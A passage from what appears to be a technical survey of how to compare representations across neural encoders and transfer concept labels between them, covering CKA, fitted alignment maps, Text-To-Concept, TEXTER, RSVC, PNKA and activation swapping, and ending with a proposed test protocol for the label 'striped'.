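The guarantees above apply to any two tables of activations, but trained encoders don't produce arbitrary tables. Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that representations are approaching an accurate description of reality (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as recounted by Insulla and colleagues). If they are right, two capable encoders probably share many concepts, and a high score is more likely to reflect shared content than coincidence.

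Lu and colleagues cite several supporting studies in their survey. In one, networks that generalised better were more similar across random seeds, while overfitted ones diverged. Another found that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in early layers but converge in later ones. A third compared training with and without labels and found very similar middle layers but different final layers. That difference is less encouraging for label transfer, which usually uses final layers.

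Yamins and Nayebi argue mathematically that networks converge because a harder task leaves fewer ways to solve it. Their first result concerns ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Each unit puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero, and an affine map can't remove a kink. If affine maps relate two networks exactly both before and after a ReLU layer, the kinks must coincide, so the units that the task uses must match one to one. The matched share of the layer is at least $m/d$, where $d is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the fewest that a network of that design needs for the task.

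Their second result is that if an affine map relates two networks at a late layer, the units in the earlier layers match too. This holds for all but a negligible set of network weights, provided that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what other units compute. These theorems would support copying labels between individual units, which a high CKA score alone does not.

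The theorems are hard to apply to CLIP and DINOv2. They assume that the networks already match at some late layer, as they might if both had solved the same hard task, but CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi also find that in transformers the matching of units holds only for parts inside each layer and fails for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They leave open whether trained networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

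Convergence also affects the case for a label, mainly by changing how likely a shared concept is before one sees the score. A high CKA is evidence that two models share a concept only if that score would be less likely when they don't. If the component for the concept changes CKA only in the fourth decimal place, the score is almost equally likely whether or not they share it. Someone who thought it 90% likely that capable encoders share the concept would therefore stay near 90% after seeing a CKA of 0.95, and someone who started at 50% would stay near 50%.

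The evidence for convergence therefore has to show directly that encoders converge on fine concepts, but much of it consists of similarity scores that are barely sensitive to those concepts. The EPFL researchers' calibration has already weakened some of those scores as evidence, and Smith and colleagues have weakened the stitching evidence by stitching unrelated networks together. Two encoders could still converge, even if stitching is a poor way to detect it.

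### Low scores and failed stitches

A low CKA is compatible with perfect label transfer. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two networks that compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has $M$ copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other network has the reverse. An invertible linear map relates them exactly, so every name that fits a direction in one can move to the other. Their CKA is

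$$\frac{2M}{M^2 + 1} ,$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Outliers can have a similar effect. Yamins and Nayebi propose a corrected CKA that gives each distinct feature one vote, however many copies a network has. Under the conditions of their theorems, an exact affine match then gives a score of 1, but the correction requires knowing which features the networks actually use.

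A poor regression fit is more serious, because the regression is the alignment map. But the fit is usually reported as the total variance explained across all of the labelled model's features. A map that predicts only 30% of that variance could still predict stripes perfectly, and a label for stripes would then transfer as well as it would through a map with no error. Even if the map predicts a concept poorly, the other model might encode that concept in a nonlinear form that an affine map can't use.

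Failed stitches are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes. The sender may lack information that the receiver's task requires, or hold it in a form that the stitch can't translate. The receiver's later layers may magnify a small mismatch, or training may miss a good stitch that exists, as it did for Mai and colleagues at early layers. The sender may also be bad at the task. Under the conditions of Insulla and colleagues' second theorem, such a sender can't produce a good stitched network, however well the two models agree on particular concepts. A sender that fails on ImageNet's thousand categories might still have a clear direction for stripes, but we couldn't tell that from the stitching accuracy.

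## How well text labels survive a fitted map

Alignment maps fitted on ordinary photographs transfer the names of broad categories well. They transfer the names of concepts that vary little in those photographs less well, and this loss barely affects the usual measures of fit.

### Fitting a map to CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues introduced these maps with their Text-To-Concept method. They fitted a map from each of several encoders to the image encoder of a CLIP model. The several encoders had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet. The CLIP encoder had about 80 million parameters and a training set about 300 times as large. Each fit took about six passes through ImageNet's training images.

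Each concept vector was the average text embedding of several templates filled with the concept's name, such as "a photo of the small dog". For contexts such as "in a tree", the average also covered the names of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so that the vector depended less on any one object. Mapping the text vector into the unlabelled model's space worked less well than mapping the images into CLIP's, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most of the other models.

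These maps also work for categories that were absent from the fitting images. In one test, the researchers mapped three encoders to a fourth and applied the fourth encoder's classifier to the result. Fitting the maps on images from about a third of ImageNet's categories was enough to recover that classifier's usual accuracy. This is better evidence of correspondence than a stitch trained on class labels can give, because the two models have to be related in much the same way for the remaining categories.

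Accuracy after mapping is an imperfect measure of how closely the mapped features copy the target model's. When the source was a supervised vision transformer, the mapped features classified better than the target model's own. A perfect copy would have classified equally well, so accuracy also rises when the source separates the categories clearly.

In an appendix, Moayeri and colleagues compared their ordinary map, fitted by direct matching, with one fitted by task-loss matching. They trained the second map to classify ImageNet photos correctly, using CLIP's embeddings of the category names as a fixed classifier. Its accuracy was about 5% higher than the ordinary map's on tasks that resembled ImageNet and about 11% lower on unrelated ones, which included textures, shapes and hair colour. This fits their warning that training for one set of classes can discard information those classes don't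 need.

### The transferred score is a prediction of CLIP's score

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centered activation tables of the unlabelled model and CLIP. The least-squares map $W$ satisfies

$$X^\top X\,W = X^\top Y .$$

Multiplying both sides by a text vector $t$ gives

$$X^\top X\,(Wt) = X^\top (Yt) .$$

This is the equation for a smaller regression that uses $X$ to predict the single column $Yt$, which contains CLIP's score for the phrase on each image. The transferred score $X(Wt)$ is therefore the best linear prediction of CLIP's score from the unlabelled model's activations. This holds only approximately because Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map by gradient descent with a small penalty on large weights.

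The map predicts CLIP's score for a concept, which may not accurately measure the concept. If CLIP's score for "striped" depends partly on whether the image contains zebras, the map learns that dependence too, and even a perfect map would reproduce the error.

The regression also uses any cue that correlates with CLIP's score on the fitting images. In the bird example, it predicted CLIP's bill score from water and still reached an $R^2$ of 0.81, although the encoder had no bill feature.

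A least-squares prediction has only $R^2$ times the variance of the score it predicts. If the $R^2$ for a phrase is close to zero, every mapped image gets roughly CLIP's average score for that phrase. When each image is labeled with its highest-scoring phrase, whether the poorly predicted phrase is chosen then depends almost entirely on the other phrases' scores.

### What a good overall fit can hide

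Moayeri and colleagues report an $R^2$ above 0.6 for many pairs of models. This figure covers the whole of the target's activations. To see how it relates to single concepts, split CLIP's activations into principal components with eigenvalues $\mu_i$, and let $R_i^2$ be the share of component $i$ that the map predicts. The components are at right angles, so the squared errors along them add up to the total squared error. The error along component $i$ is proportional to $\mu_i(1-R_i^2)$, which gives

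$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i R_i^2}{\sum_i \mu_i} .$$

The overall fit is an average over components, weighted by variance. Averaging equally over CLIP's coordinates would change those weights, but it could hide a missing concept just as easily.

For example, suppose the 512 components of this CLIP model's output have variances proportional to $1/i$, as in earlier sections. A map that predicts the first 33 perfectly and the other 479 not at all has an $R^2$ of 0.60. If a concept lies along component 50, losing it lowers the overall $R^2$ by at most 0.003. That is about twelve times its effect on linear CKA, but still too small to notice.

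Evidence about individual components comes mostly from the largest ones. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between the top 40 components of pairs of models and checked whether each component depended mainly on components of similar rank in the other model. The correspondence was strongest for the first few components. It held among CLIP models, among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ResNets, but not among supervised vision transformers.

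$R^2$ is easy to compute for the phrase one wants to transfer, because $Yt$ requires no labelled images. A low $R^2$ on held-out photographs means the map can't reproduce CLIP's score for the phrase, so there is little reason to use the phrase as a label. A high $R^2$ doesn't show whether the prediction comes from the right cue.

### Zero-shot accuracy on categories, digits and colours

In zero-shot classification, a model picks the best-fitting category name for an image without any labelled examples of the categories. It picks the name with the highest predicted CLIP score. Because it compares every name with the same mapped image vector, the vector's length doesn't affect the choice.

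The maps did well on broad categories. On a task with 17 groups of ImageNet categories, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards, self-supervised vision transformers, which had never received category labels, reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Accuracy also stayed high on images unlike ImageNet's, such as small or black-and-white pictures, and in a few cases it exceeded CLIP's. But differences between broad categories probably account for much of the variance in CLIP's activations, so a squared-error fit should preserve the names of these categories best.

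Most encoders were barely better than chance at naming digits. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes to its input did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since training on ImageNet does little to require it.

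The map may also be at fault. ImageNet photographs seldom differ mainly in which digit they show, so the regression had little to learn from. If the predicted scores for the ten digits hardly vary between images, the same digit scores highest for nearly every image and accuracy is close to chance. Smith and colleagues' probes recognised 82.9% of digits from the last block of an untrained ResNet-18, which suggests that digit shape can be readable from a network that wasn't trained to recognise digits. Training linear probes on the encoders that failed would show which explanation is right.

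Most of the encoders beat CLIP at naming colours, but the test had only eleven images, each a plain patch of one colour, so each image accounts for about nine percentage points of the score. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be less sensitive to colour than to other simple properties. However, a map fitted to CLIP's vectors can learn colour names only from CLIP's response to photographs, so CLIP may respond well enough to coloured objects but oddly to plain patches.

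### Attributes, searches and one-word names

A test with real photographs gave the opposite result for colour. RIVAL10 is a set of ImageNet photos in ten classes, annotated with 28 attributes such as colours and body parts. Moayeri and colleagues scored each photo for each attribute by mapping a ResNet-50's activations to CLIP. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, so a photo with the attribute outscored one without it in about four of five random pairs. The scores were most reliable for parts, with almost perfect results for some, and least reliable for colours.

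The good results for parts may come partly from differences between classes. A score that only measured whether a photo showed a car or truck would do well on an attribute such as "wheels", even if the wheels themselves had no effect on it. Comparing photos within each class would remove this advantage.

The researchers next trained a linear classifier on the 28 attribute scores alone. It reached 93.8%, close to the 94.5% of a classifier given the true attribute labels. This is weak evidence that the names are right, because nine suitable directions are enough to separate ten classes, by the rank argument used earlier for stitches. A useful control would be to train a classifier on scores for 28 unrelated phrases, which might do nearly as well.

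The attribute names matter when someone uses them to explain the classifier's mistakes. In one example, it misclassified a truck as a ship, and the attribute that contributed most to "ship" was "blue". Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the blue sky in the photo and the blue water and sky common in pictures of ships. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on a colour name, and colour names transferred worst.

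Some uses don't require a label to be precise. When the researchers compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, whose photos come from people's homes, scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet. A feature that responded to furniture would have revealed the same shift.

The paper's image searches are more demanding because they combine conditions that normally conflict. One looked for photos that scored far above average for "skis" but well below average for "snow" and "human". It found suitable photos, which is slight evidence that the "skis" direction in that encoder doesn't simply respond to snow. The paper shows only a few searches and gives no error rate, so the evidence doesn't go further than that.

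Moayeri and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, from a direction to a word. An ImageNet classifier has one weight vector for each category. They mapped these vectors to CLIP's space and used an existing captioning method, which combines CLIP with the language model GPT-2, to produce one word for each. Human raters then compared the words with photos of the category:

| Classifier | Word relevant to the photos | Word for the main object or a similar one | Word for the main object |
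|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5% | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
| DINO vision transformer | 92.2% | 76.5% | 60.5% |

In about a tenth of cases, the word named something else that often appears in the photos. "Water tower" became "freeway" for the DINO model, and "mosquito net" became "bedroom" for both that model and the ResNet-50. Such a word may still describe the cue correctly, because a classifier might recognise mosquito nets partly by the bed. The raters judged whether the words suited the photos, so we can't tell from their answers whether a word is wrong or correctly names a cue the classifier wasn't meant to use.

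### Naming the features behind a prediction

Yamauchi and colleagues designed their method, TEXTER, for the problem behind the "cushions" explanation, where the words described the photo and not the reason for the prediction. They kept the affine map from Text-To-Concept and changed the input to it:

1. TEXTER estimates how much each unit contributed to the predicted class and selects the top six.
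2. It generates a "concept image" that strongly activates those units.
3. It runs this image through the classifier's encoder and the map to CLIP.
4. It ranks about 130 candidate phrases, which other AI models wrote for the predicted class, and returns the closest three.

The second step works for ResNets, but vision transformers required a change to the method. A standard ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the concept images to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, because its units mix many features. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when the researchers selected features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw units.

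TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did. For a ResNet-50, the average similarity in CLIP's space was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random from the same candidates. The comparison favours TEXTER, which generated the concept images used to score all three. It shows that the phrases describe those images, but is weaker evidence that they describe the classifier's reasons.

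TEXTER does not change the map, so it can inherit the map's mistakes. If the map predicts CLIP's "broad bill" score from a water feature, TEXTER may pick out that feature when it selects the units that mattered most, and still name it "broad bill". The map also has to work on generated images, although it was fitted on photographs.

TEXTER's explanations can be hard to interpret. When a classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, the explanation included "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. But TEXTER built the concept image from units that support "stick insect", so the phrase could describe what those units usually respond to rather than what activated them in this photo.

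Yamauchi and colleagues also describe two related methods. The first, ZSNLE, maps in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text vectors to the classifier's weights. It uses a small nonlinear network, whereas Moayeri and colleagues used only affine maps in order to preserve meaning. The second splits an image's representation into contributions from parts of the network and matches each part to text.

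### Matching captions by maximising CKA

Maniparambil and colleagues used CKA to match images to text. They paired vision encoders with a language encoder trained without images, and started with 320 photos and their correct captions. They added 500 photos with shuffled captions and searched for the caption order that gave the highest CKA. An exact search is infeasible, so they used an approximate algorithm that kept the 320 known pairs fixed.

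For classification, where each image needs a label of its own, they added one image and one candidate description at a time to the known pairs and chose the description that gave the highest CKA. The table shows the percentage of correct matches, with a linear map fitted on 320 pairs for comparison:

| Vision encoder | COCO captions, CKA | COCO captions, linear map | NoCaps captions, CKA | ImageNet-100 categories, CKA |
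|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder | 72.3 | 42.7 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 31.3 | 46.7 | 83.3 |
| DINOv2 | 66.0 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 67.7 |

The CKA method matched far more captions than the roughly 0.2% expected from guessing, so the arrangements of images and captions must have much in common. The linear map did much worse on captions, but it had fewer known pairs than features to fit. It beat the CKA method with all three encoders on the ImageNet-100 categories.

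Matching whole items requires much less than matching every concept. Nine independent yes-or-no concepts that each split the photos in half could distinguish 512 photos, more than the 500 in the test. Real concepts overlap, so more would be needed, but an encoder could still match most captions using people, animals, vehicles and settings. It could match a caption about a zebra in a field without a feature for stripes. A test for stripes would need captions that differ only in that detail, such as "a striped cat on a sofa" and "a black cat on a sofa".

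The results also depend on which concepts the task requires. ConvNeXt, which was trained on ImageNet labels, scored about 15 points higher than the other two encoders at naming ImageNet categories. But it scored lowest on NoCaps, whose photos include objects absent from COCO, the source of the known pairs. An encoder's success at one kind of matching is therefore a poor guide to which labels will work with it.

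Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before computing CKA raised accuracy on COCO from 56.2% to 65.5%. Ordinary CKA had evidently given too little weight to low-variance features that help distinguish one photo from another, which supports the earlier point about small dimensions.

The text encoder with the higher CKA matched fewer captions. On a set of English captions, CLIP's image encoder had a CKA of 0.57 with its own text encoder and 0.65 with a multilingual encoder trained only on text. Direct comparison with CLIP's text vectors matched 81.5% of the captions, while maximising CKA with the multilingual encoder matched 51.6%. CLIP's training had put images and text in the same directions, which helps direct comparison, but CKA does not measure this because rotating the vectors leaves the score unchanged.

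### Moving features between language models

Few vision studies have followed many individual features through a map, but Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did so for language models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2). Both models in a pair had learned from similar text and split it into the same tokens. These conditions are more favourable than those for transfer from CLIP to DINOv2, and results from text need not carry over to images.

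They fitted two maps at once by direct matching, one in each direction, and added a penalty for failing to undo each other. They then moved three kinds of object from one model to the other.

The first thing transferred was a whole sparse autoencoder, whose features someone may already have named. It fitted the larger model much less well than the smaller one. The share of variance it failed to explain rose from 21% to 42% in the Gemma pair and from 11% to 39% in the GPT-2 pair, partly because the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so its features can't cover the larger model's space. The transferred autoencoder was still a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, training from it reached a high standard with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

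The second was a set of linear probes, which transfer by the same formula as text labels. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model's full activations were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on that model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features beat random features on most tasks but did poorly at recognising programming and human languages. Retraining those probes on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the map had preserved the information but the old weights no longer combined it correctly. A concept can therefore be readable in the second model even when the transferred direction for it is wrong.

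The third was a set of steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when someone adjusts its activations along them. These vectors were meant to make Gemma answer in a particular language. The table shows how often the smaller model did so with its own vector and with one transferred from the larger model:

| Language | Own vector | Transferred vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
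| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on web text, and transfer worked better for languages that are common in it. A squared-error fit would produce this pattern because a rare language adds little to the total error. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, since the two models may also represent rare languages differently. In the other direction, Greek fell from 87% to 4%. For French, the larger model's own vector worked only 9% of the time, while the transferred one worked 69% of the time, so a model's own vector isn't always the best available.

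Steering towards particular answer formats transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special markers in chat prompts, which the web text didn't contain. A map fitted on ImageNet photographs may fail on digits for a similar reason.

To find out which kinds of feature transfer, they had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic if it responded to only some. They then compared each feature's estimated effect on the next word before and after transfer. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most text labels for vision models would be semantic in this sense, so an average over features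 would be a poor guide to how well any one label transfers.

A few features with known functions kept their roles after transfer. One feature in the smaller GPT-2 model switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between words) by directing its attention to the start of the text. The transferred feature did the same to a head in the larger model, but it also acted as an activating feature there, which Chen and colleagues could not explain. The label "deactivation feature" would therefore describe only part of what it does in the larger model.

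## Checking correspondence one concept at a time

A score for a whole layer averages over hundreds of pairs of directions, but whether the name "striped" has transferred correctly depends on just one pair. Several newer methods score each concept or each image separately. They can show that the unlabelled model lacks a particular concept, but most still measure agreement on ordinary photographs, where different cues often occur together.

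### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare two image classifiers on one category at a time. Their method, RSVC, has four steps:

1. Collect the images that either model assigns to the category and cut each into 16 patches.
2. Factor each model's activations for the patches as $A \approx UV$. Each of the ten rows of $V$ is a concept vector, and the matching column of $U$ lists how strongly each patch shows that concept.
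3. Fit a linear regression that predicts one model's $U$ from the other model's full activations, with a penalty that favours using few units.
4. On new images, correlate each concept's predicted strengths with its real ones.

Each concept gets a score between −1 and 1. The score measures how well a linear readout of the other model can recover the concept.

To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s to identify birds. In the first network's training images, a pink square appeared on 70% of the photos of common eiders, a species of duck. In the second network's, it appeared on half the photos of every species, so it was useless for identification. The first network developed a concept for the square, which scored about 0 when predicted from the second network. Its concepts for the eider's black and white plumage and for water scored very high. Every eider in the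 test photos had a square, so the method could separate the square from the duck only because it used patches of the photos, some of which contained the duck without the square.

For pairs of ordinary networks, most concepts scored above 0.6. After fine-tuning on bird photos, DINO and MAE averaged 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two DINO models fine-tuned with different random seeds. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer could not reproduce. The transformer's best prediction was too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. An alignment map would have the same error and would attach the label "hands lifting a barbell" to a direction that mostly tracks the equipment.

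People often check a concept's name by looking at the images that score highest for it, but this check can miss this kind of error. Squared error penalises mistakes on the highest values most, so a concept and its prediction can have the same top images even if their other scores are unrelated. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also inspect the patches where the prediction was furthest above or below the true value.

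RSVC can fail because its scores depend on which concepts the factorisation produces. One model's concept might combine a dog's ears and snout while the other model's concepts separate them. Predicting from the full activations avoids part of this problem, but going from 10 concepts to 20 still disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones. A high score also doesn't show that two concepts respond to the same cue, unless the patches separate that cue from others that appear with it, as they did for the square.

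Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested whether poor predictions affect the classifier's output. They replaced one concept's strengths with the values predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations and ran the classifier on them. Worse predictions changed the class probabilities more for important concepts but had no effect for unimportant ones. This measures the concept's role in the model it came from. The other model might contain the same information without using it, so the test doesn't establish that the concept plays the same role in both.

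### Matching clusters of patches

Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a dense cluster of patches in activation space, which need not lie along a single direction. They compared four vision transformers with the same architecture: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE. From each layer they took one patch region per photo for a quarter of ImageNet's training set, compressed the activations and clustered them. Each patch $i$ then has a membership score between 0 and 1 for every cluster. If $p_i$ is its score for a cluster in one model and $q_i$ its score for a cluster in the other, the distance between the two clusters is the average over all pairs of patches of

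$$\big|\, |p_i - p_j| - |q_i - q_j| \,\big| .$$

The distance is 0 if both clusters group the patches identically. This tests for the same arrangement, one pair of clusters at a time.

In the sixth layer of DINO and MAE, the most closely matched concepts included zebra stripes and blurriness, while fog-like textures had no good counterpart. Later layers differed more between models than earlier ones. In the eleventh layer, the supervised model's concepts were the least organised by meaning, although that judgement rests partly on visual inspection.

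Small distances are hard to interpret for rare concepts. If two unrelated clusters each contain half the patches, the distance between them is 0.5. If each contains only 1%, the distance is about 0.04, because most pairs of patches lie outside both clusters. For a rare concept such as zebra stripes, a researcher should therefore compare the distance with the one found after shuffling one model's membership scores.

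The clusters are also unstable. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran the procedure twice on the same late layers, the two results typically had an overall similarity of about 0.84, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated divisions of the patches into ten equal groups would score 0.82 if every patch belonged to exactly one group. Graded memberships change that baseline, but 0.84 is not clear evidence of stability. The algorithm also left many patches unassigned to any cluster. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that even a stable cluster can be ambiguous, because a concept for a colour may appear only on dogs if ImageNet has no other patches of that colour.

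### One dictionary for several encoders

The shared autoencoder of Thasarathan and colleagues has a separate encoder and decoder for each of three models, and all three share a list of 6,144 features. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations and adjusts the weights to reconstruct all three models' activations from that code. A feature's shared position in the list doesn't guarantee that it responds to the same thing in every model.

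Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature fires, meaning that its value for a patch exceeds a threshold. Over 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. Features can fire equally often on different patches, so they also measured how often a feature that fires in one model fires on the same patch in both others. For about the first 100 features, ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Overall, the rate was only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the supervised transformer and 34% for SigLIP. A name copied from SigLIP to DINOv2 just because the features share a position would often be wrong.

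The shared features also differ from those found by autoencoders trained on one model. Only 23% of the shared features had a close match in SigLIP's own autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the supervised transformer's. Features that often fired together were more likely to have a match. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Alternatively, it may favour directions that are easy to predict from several models, whether or not they follow one cue. Their baseline was random vectors, which almost never matched. A second autoencoder trained on the same model would be a better baseline, because two runs may learn different features anyway.

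Features that fire on the same patches come closer to showing a shared cue than a layer-wide score does, but the result still depends on which photos the researchers used. One feature appeared to respond to brown grass in photographs. When the researchers generated images to activate it strongly in each model, some models' images also contained birds. The label "brown grass" fits the photographs but omits something that affects the feature in some models.

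### Scores for single images

Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment (PNKA), which Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced, breaks a CKA-like score down by image instead of by concept. It takes one image's row from each centered Gram matrix and computes the cosine between the two rows:

$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \frac{\sum_j (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\lVert (XX^\top)_{i} \rVert \, \lVert (YY^\top)_{i} \rVert} .$$

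A per-image similarity score tests whether two models place an image similarly in relation to the rest. Kolling and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, using the last layer before the output. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the category of these low-scoring images. Deliberately distorted images also scored lower than untouched ones.

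Every single-image score can still be high when one model lacks a concept. In the earlier example, two models share an indoor-outdoor feature, but only the labelled model has a stripe feature, which accounts for 5% of that model's variance. If half the photos are striped, every photo scores 0.999. If only 1% are striped and the variances stay the same, the striped photos score 0.89 and the others almost 1. CKA is 0.999 in both cases. Single-image scores can thus reveal a missing concept when it is rare and strongly affects the images that show it.

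PNKA scores can also show when a single image is responsible for a high CKA. In the earlier example, a shared outlier raised the CKA of two unrelated models to 0.90. The outlier's PNKA would be about 0.98, while the other images would average below 0.1.

The same measure can help name single units. Kolling and colleagues removed one unit at a time from a ResNet-18 and looked for the images whose scores against the full layer fell most. They chose the 50 units whose removal mainly lowered the scores of cat images and trained a linear probe on them. It recognised 98.3% of cats, compared with 82.2% for a probe on 50 random units. This supports the name "cat" for the group, although a probe that labelled too many images "cat" would also do well on cat photos.

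### Swapping activations between networks

The methods so far mostly compare what models encode, but to compare what a feature does, a researcher has to change it. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) moves part of one network's activity into another and checks whether the second network then behaves as predicted. Grant developed the method on networks that process sequences, such as one that reads some symbols and must then produce the same number of responses.

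Suppose network 1 has counted three symbols and network 2 has counted five. If their counts play the same role, putting network 2's count into network 1 should make network 1 respond five times. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be their activations. For networks of equal size, the altered activations are

$$h_1' = Q_1^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_1 h_1 + D\,Q_2 h_2\big) .$$

The matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are learned rotations, with a change of scale, that gather the relevant information into a few coordinates. $D$ selects those coordinates, and $I - D$ keeps network 1's own values for the rest. Training includes swaps both within and between the networks, to make the rotations less likely to use irrelevant activity. The method reports the share of new swaps that produce the predicted behaviour in whichever direction of transfer works worse.

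Swaps worked well between two recurrent networks trained on the same counting task. They worked poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, although CKA and RSA suggested the two were more similar than this result implies. A possible explanation from earlier research is that the transformer recomputes the count from the sequence at every step, so changing a stored value doesn't affect later steps. A name such as "number of symbols" could fit features in both networks even though those features don't play interchangeable roles.

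Grant also found that a rank-2 stitch could transfer behaviour almost perfectly, while swapping needed about four dimensions. Unlike a stitch, a swap has to work alongside whatever else the receiver represents.

Swapping tests whether features play the same role in both models, so it can miss a correctly named feature that doesn't affect a model's output. It can also succeed by transferring the wrong feature. If stripes always accompany animals in the images, a swap that transfers "animal" will produce the behaviour predicted for "striped". Grant acknowledges that his method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity. His experiments don't include vision models, where the prediction would also require an output that both models share.

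### Testing the label "striped" on new photographs

The protocol below combines these methods with controls from earlier sections. The held-out prediction and the separated cue come from Kondapaneni and colleagues, and the intervention adapts theirs and Grant's. The controls come from Maniparambil and colleagues, who shuffled pairs of photos and captions, and Bansal and colleagues, who used untrained networks. None of these papers includes the whole sequence, and the numerical examples are invented.

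Suppose the unlabelled model is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an alignment map fitted on ImageNet photos. As before, the proposed direction for "striped" is $d = Wt$. The researcher should choose the phrase, layer and map before seeing any results, because trying many combinations would eventually produce one that passes by luck.

The first test needs new photos that people have marked as striped or plain. The researcher scores each photo along $d$ and computes the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random striped photo scores higher than a random plain one. If the score were unrelated to stripes, the AUC would be 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 100 photos of each kind.

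Two further scores help locate the cause of a failure. The first is CLIP's own score for "striped" on the same photos. If it is low, the problem is in the phrase or in CLIP, and a better map won't help. The second is the score of a linear probe trained on the ResNet-50's activations with separate labelled photos. If the probe reaches 0.95 and the transferred direction only 0.60, stripes can be read from the ResNet-50's activations, but the map gives the wrong direction. The $R^2$ for CLIP's "striped" score, described earlier, can help confirm this.

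A high AUC supports the claim that the direction sorts photos like these into striped and plain, but it doesn't yet justify labeling the direction "striped". Suppose 90% of the striped photos show animals and only 10% of the plain ones do. A direction that responds only to animals would then have an AUC of 0.90.

### Separating stripes from their usual companions

The second test uses equal numbers of striped animals, plain animals, striped fabrics and plain fabrics. The researcher computes the AUC for stripes separately among the animals and among the fabrics. The animal detector's AUC falls to 0.5 in both groups, while a direction that follows stripes should have a high AUC in both.

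Matched pairs allow a finer comparison. The researcher photographs the same cushion in a striped and a plain cover, or edits the stripes out of a photo of a zebra, and records how much the score changes. If adding stripes raises the score by 1.2 on average, and replacing a fabric with an animal of the same pattern raises it by 0.3, the direction responds mainly to stripes and slightly to animals. Edited images can contain artefacts that the encoder responds to, so the set should also include unedited pairs.

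Stripes occur not only on animals but also with strong contrast and repeated edges, so the image set also needs checks, dots and sharp single lines. If a chessboard scores as highly as a zebra crossing on a direction, "high-contrast pattern" may be the right label for it. Generated images can suggest other associated features that nobody had thought of, as they did when they revealed the birds in the "brown grass" feature.

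If the direction passes, the researcher can say that it responds to stripes and not just to the tested features that often appear with them. CLIP's own "striped" score should be tested the same way. If both pass, the researcher has direct evidence that the two directions respond to the same cue.

### Shuffled pairs and an untrained encoder

These controls show how much of the result depends on the match between the two models. For the first control, the researcher randomly reassigns CLIP's vectors to different photos, refits the map, and repeats both tests. Striped and plain photos differ in many ways, so an arbitrary direction may separate them by accident. The researcher therefore fits a hundred shuffled maps to find the range of accidental AUCs. The real map's AUC should lie clearly above that range.

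A second version reassigns CLIP's vectors only among photos of the same ImageNet category, so zebras stay paired with zebras. The map can learn only from differences between categories. If this map finds stripes on cushions as well as the original does, the name may still be right, but matching individual photos added no evidence for it. If the original map does better, the two models' representations of stripes also correspond within categories.

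For the other control, the researcher fits a map from an untrained ResNet-50. Stripes are a simple pattern, and earlier experiments showed that probes can classify even digits from an untrained network. If the untrained map does as well as the trained one on the separated images, the direction may still track stripes, but its success isn't evidence that the ResNet-50 learned a feature for them. If the trained encoder did clearly better, that would support the claim that it learned one.

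### Changing the stripe score inside the network

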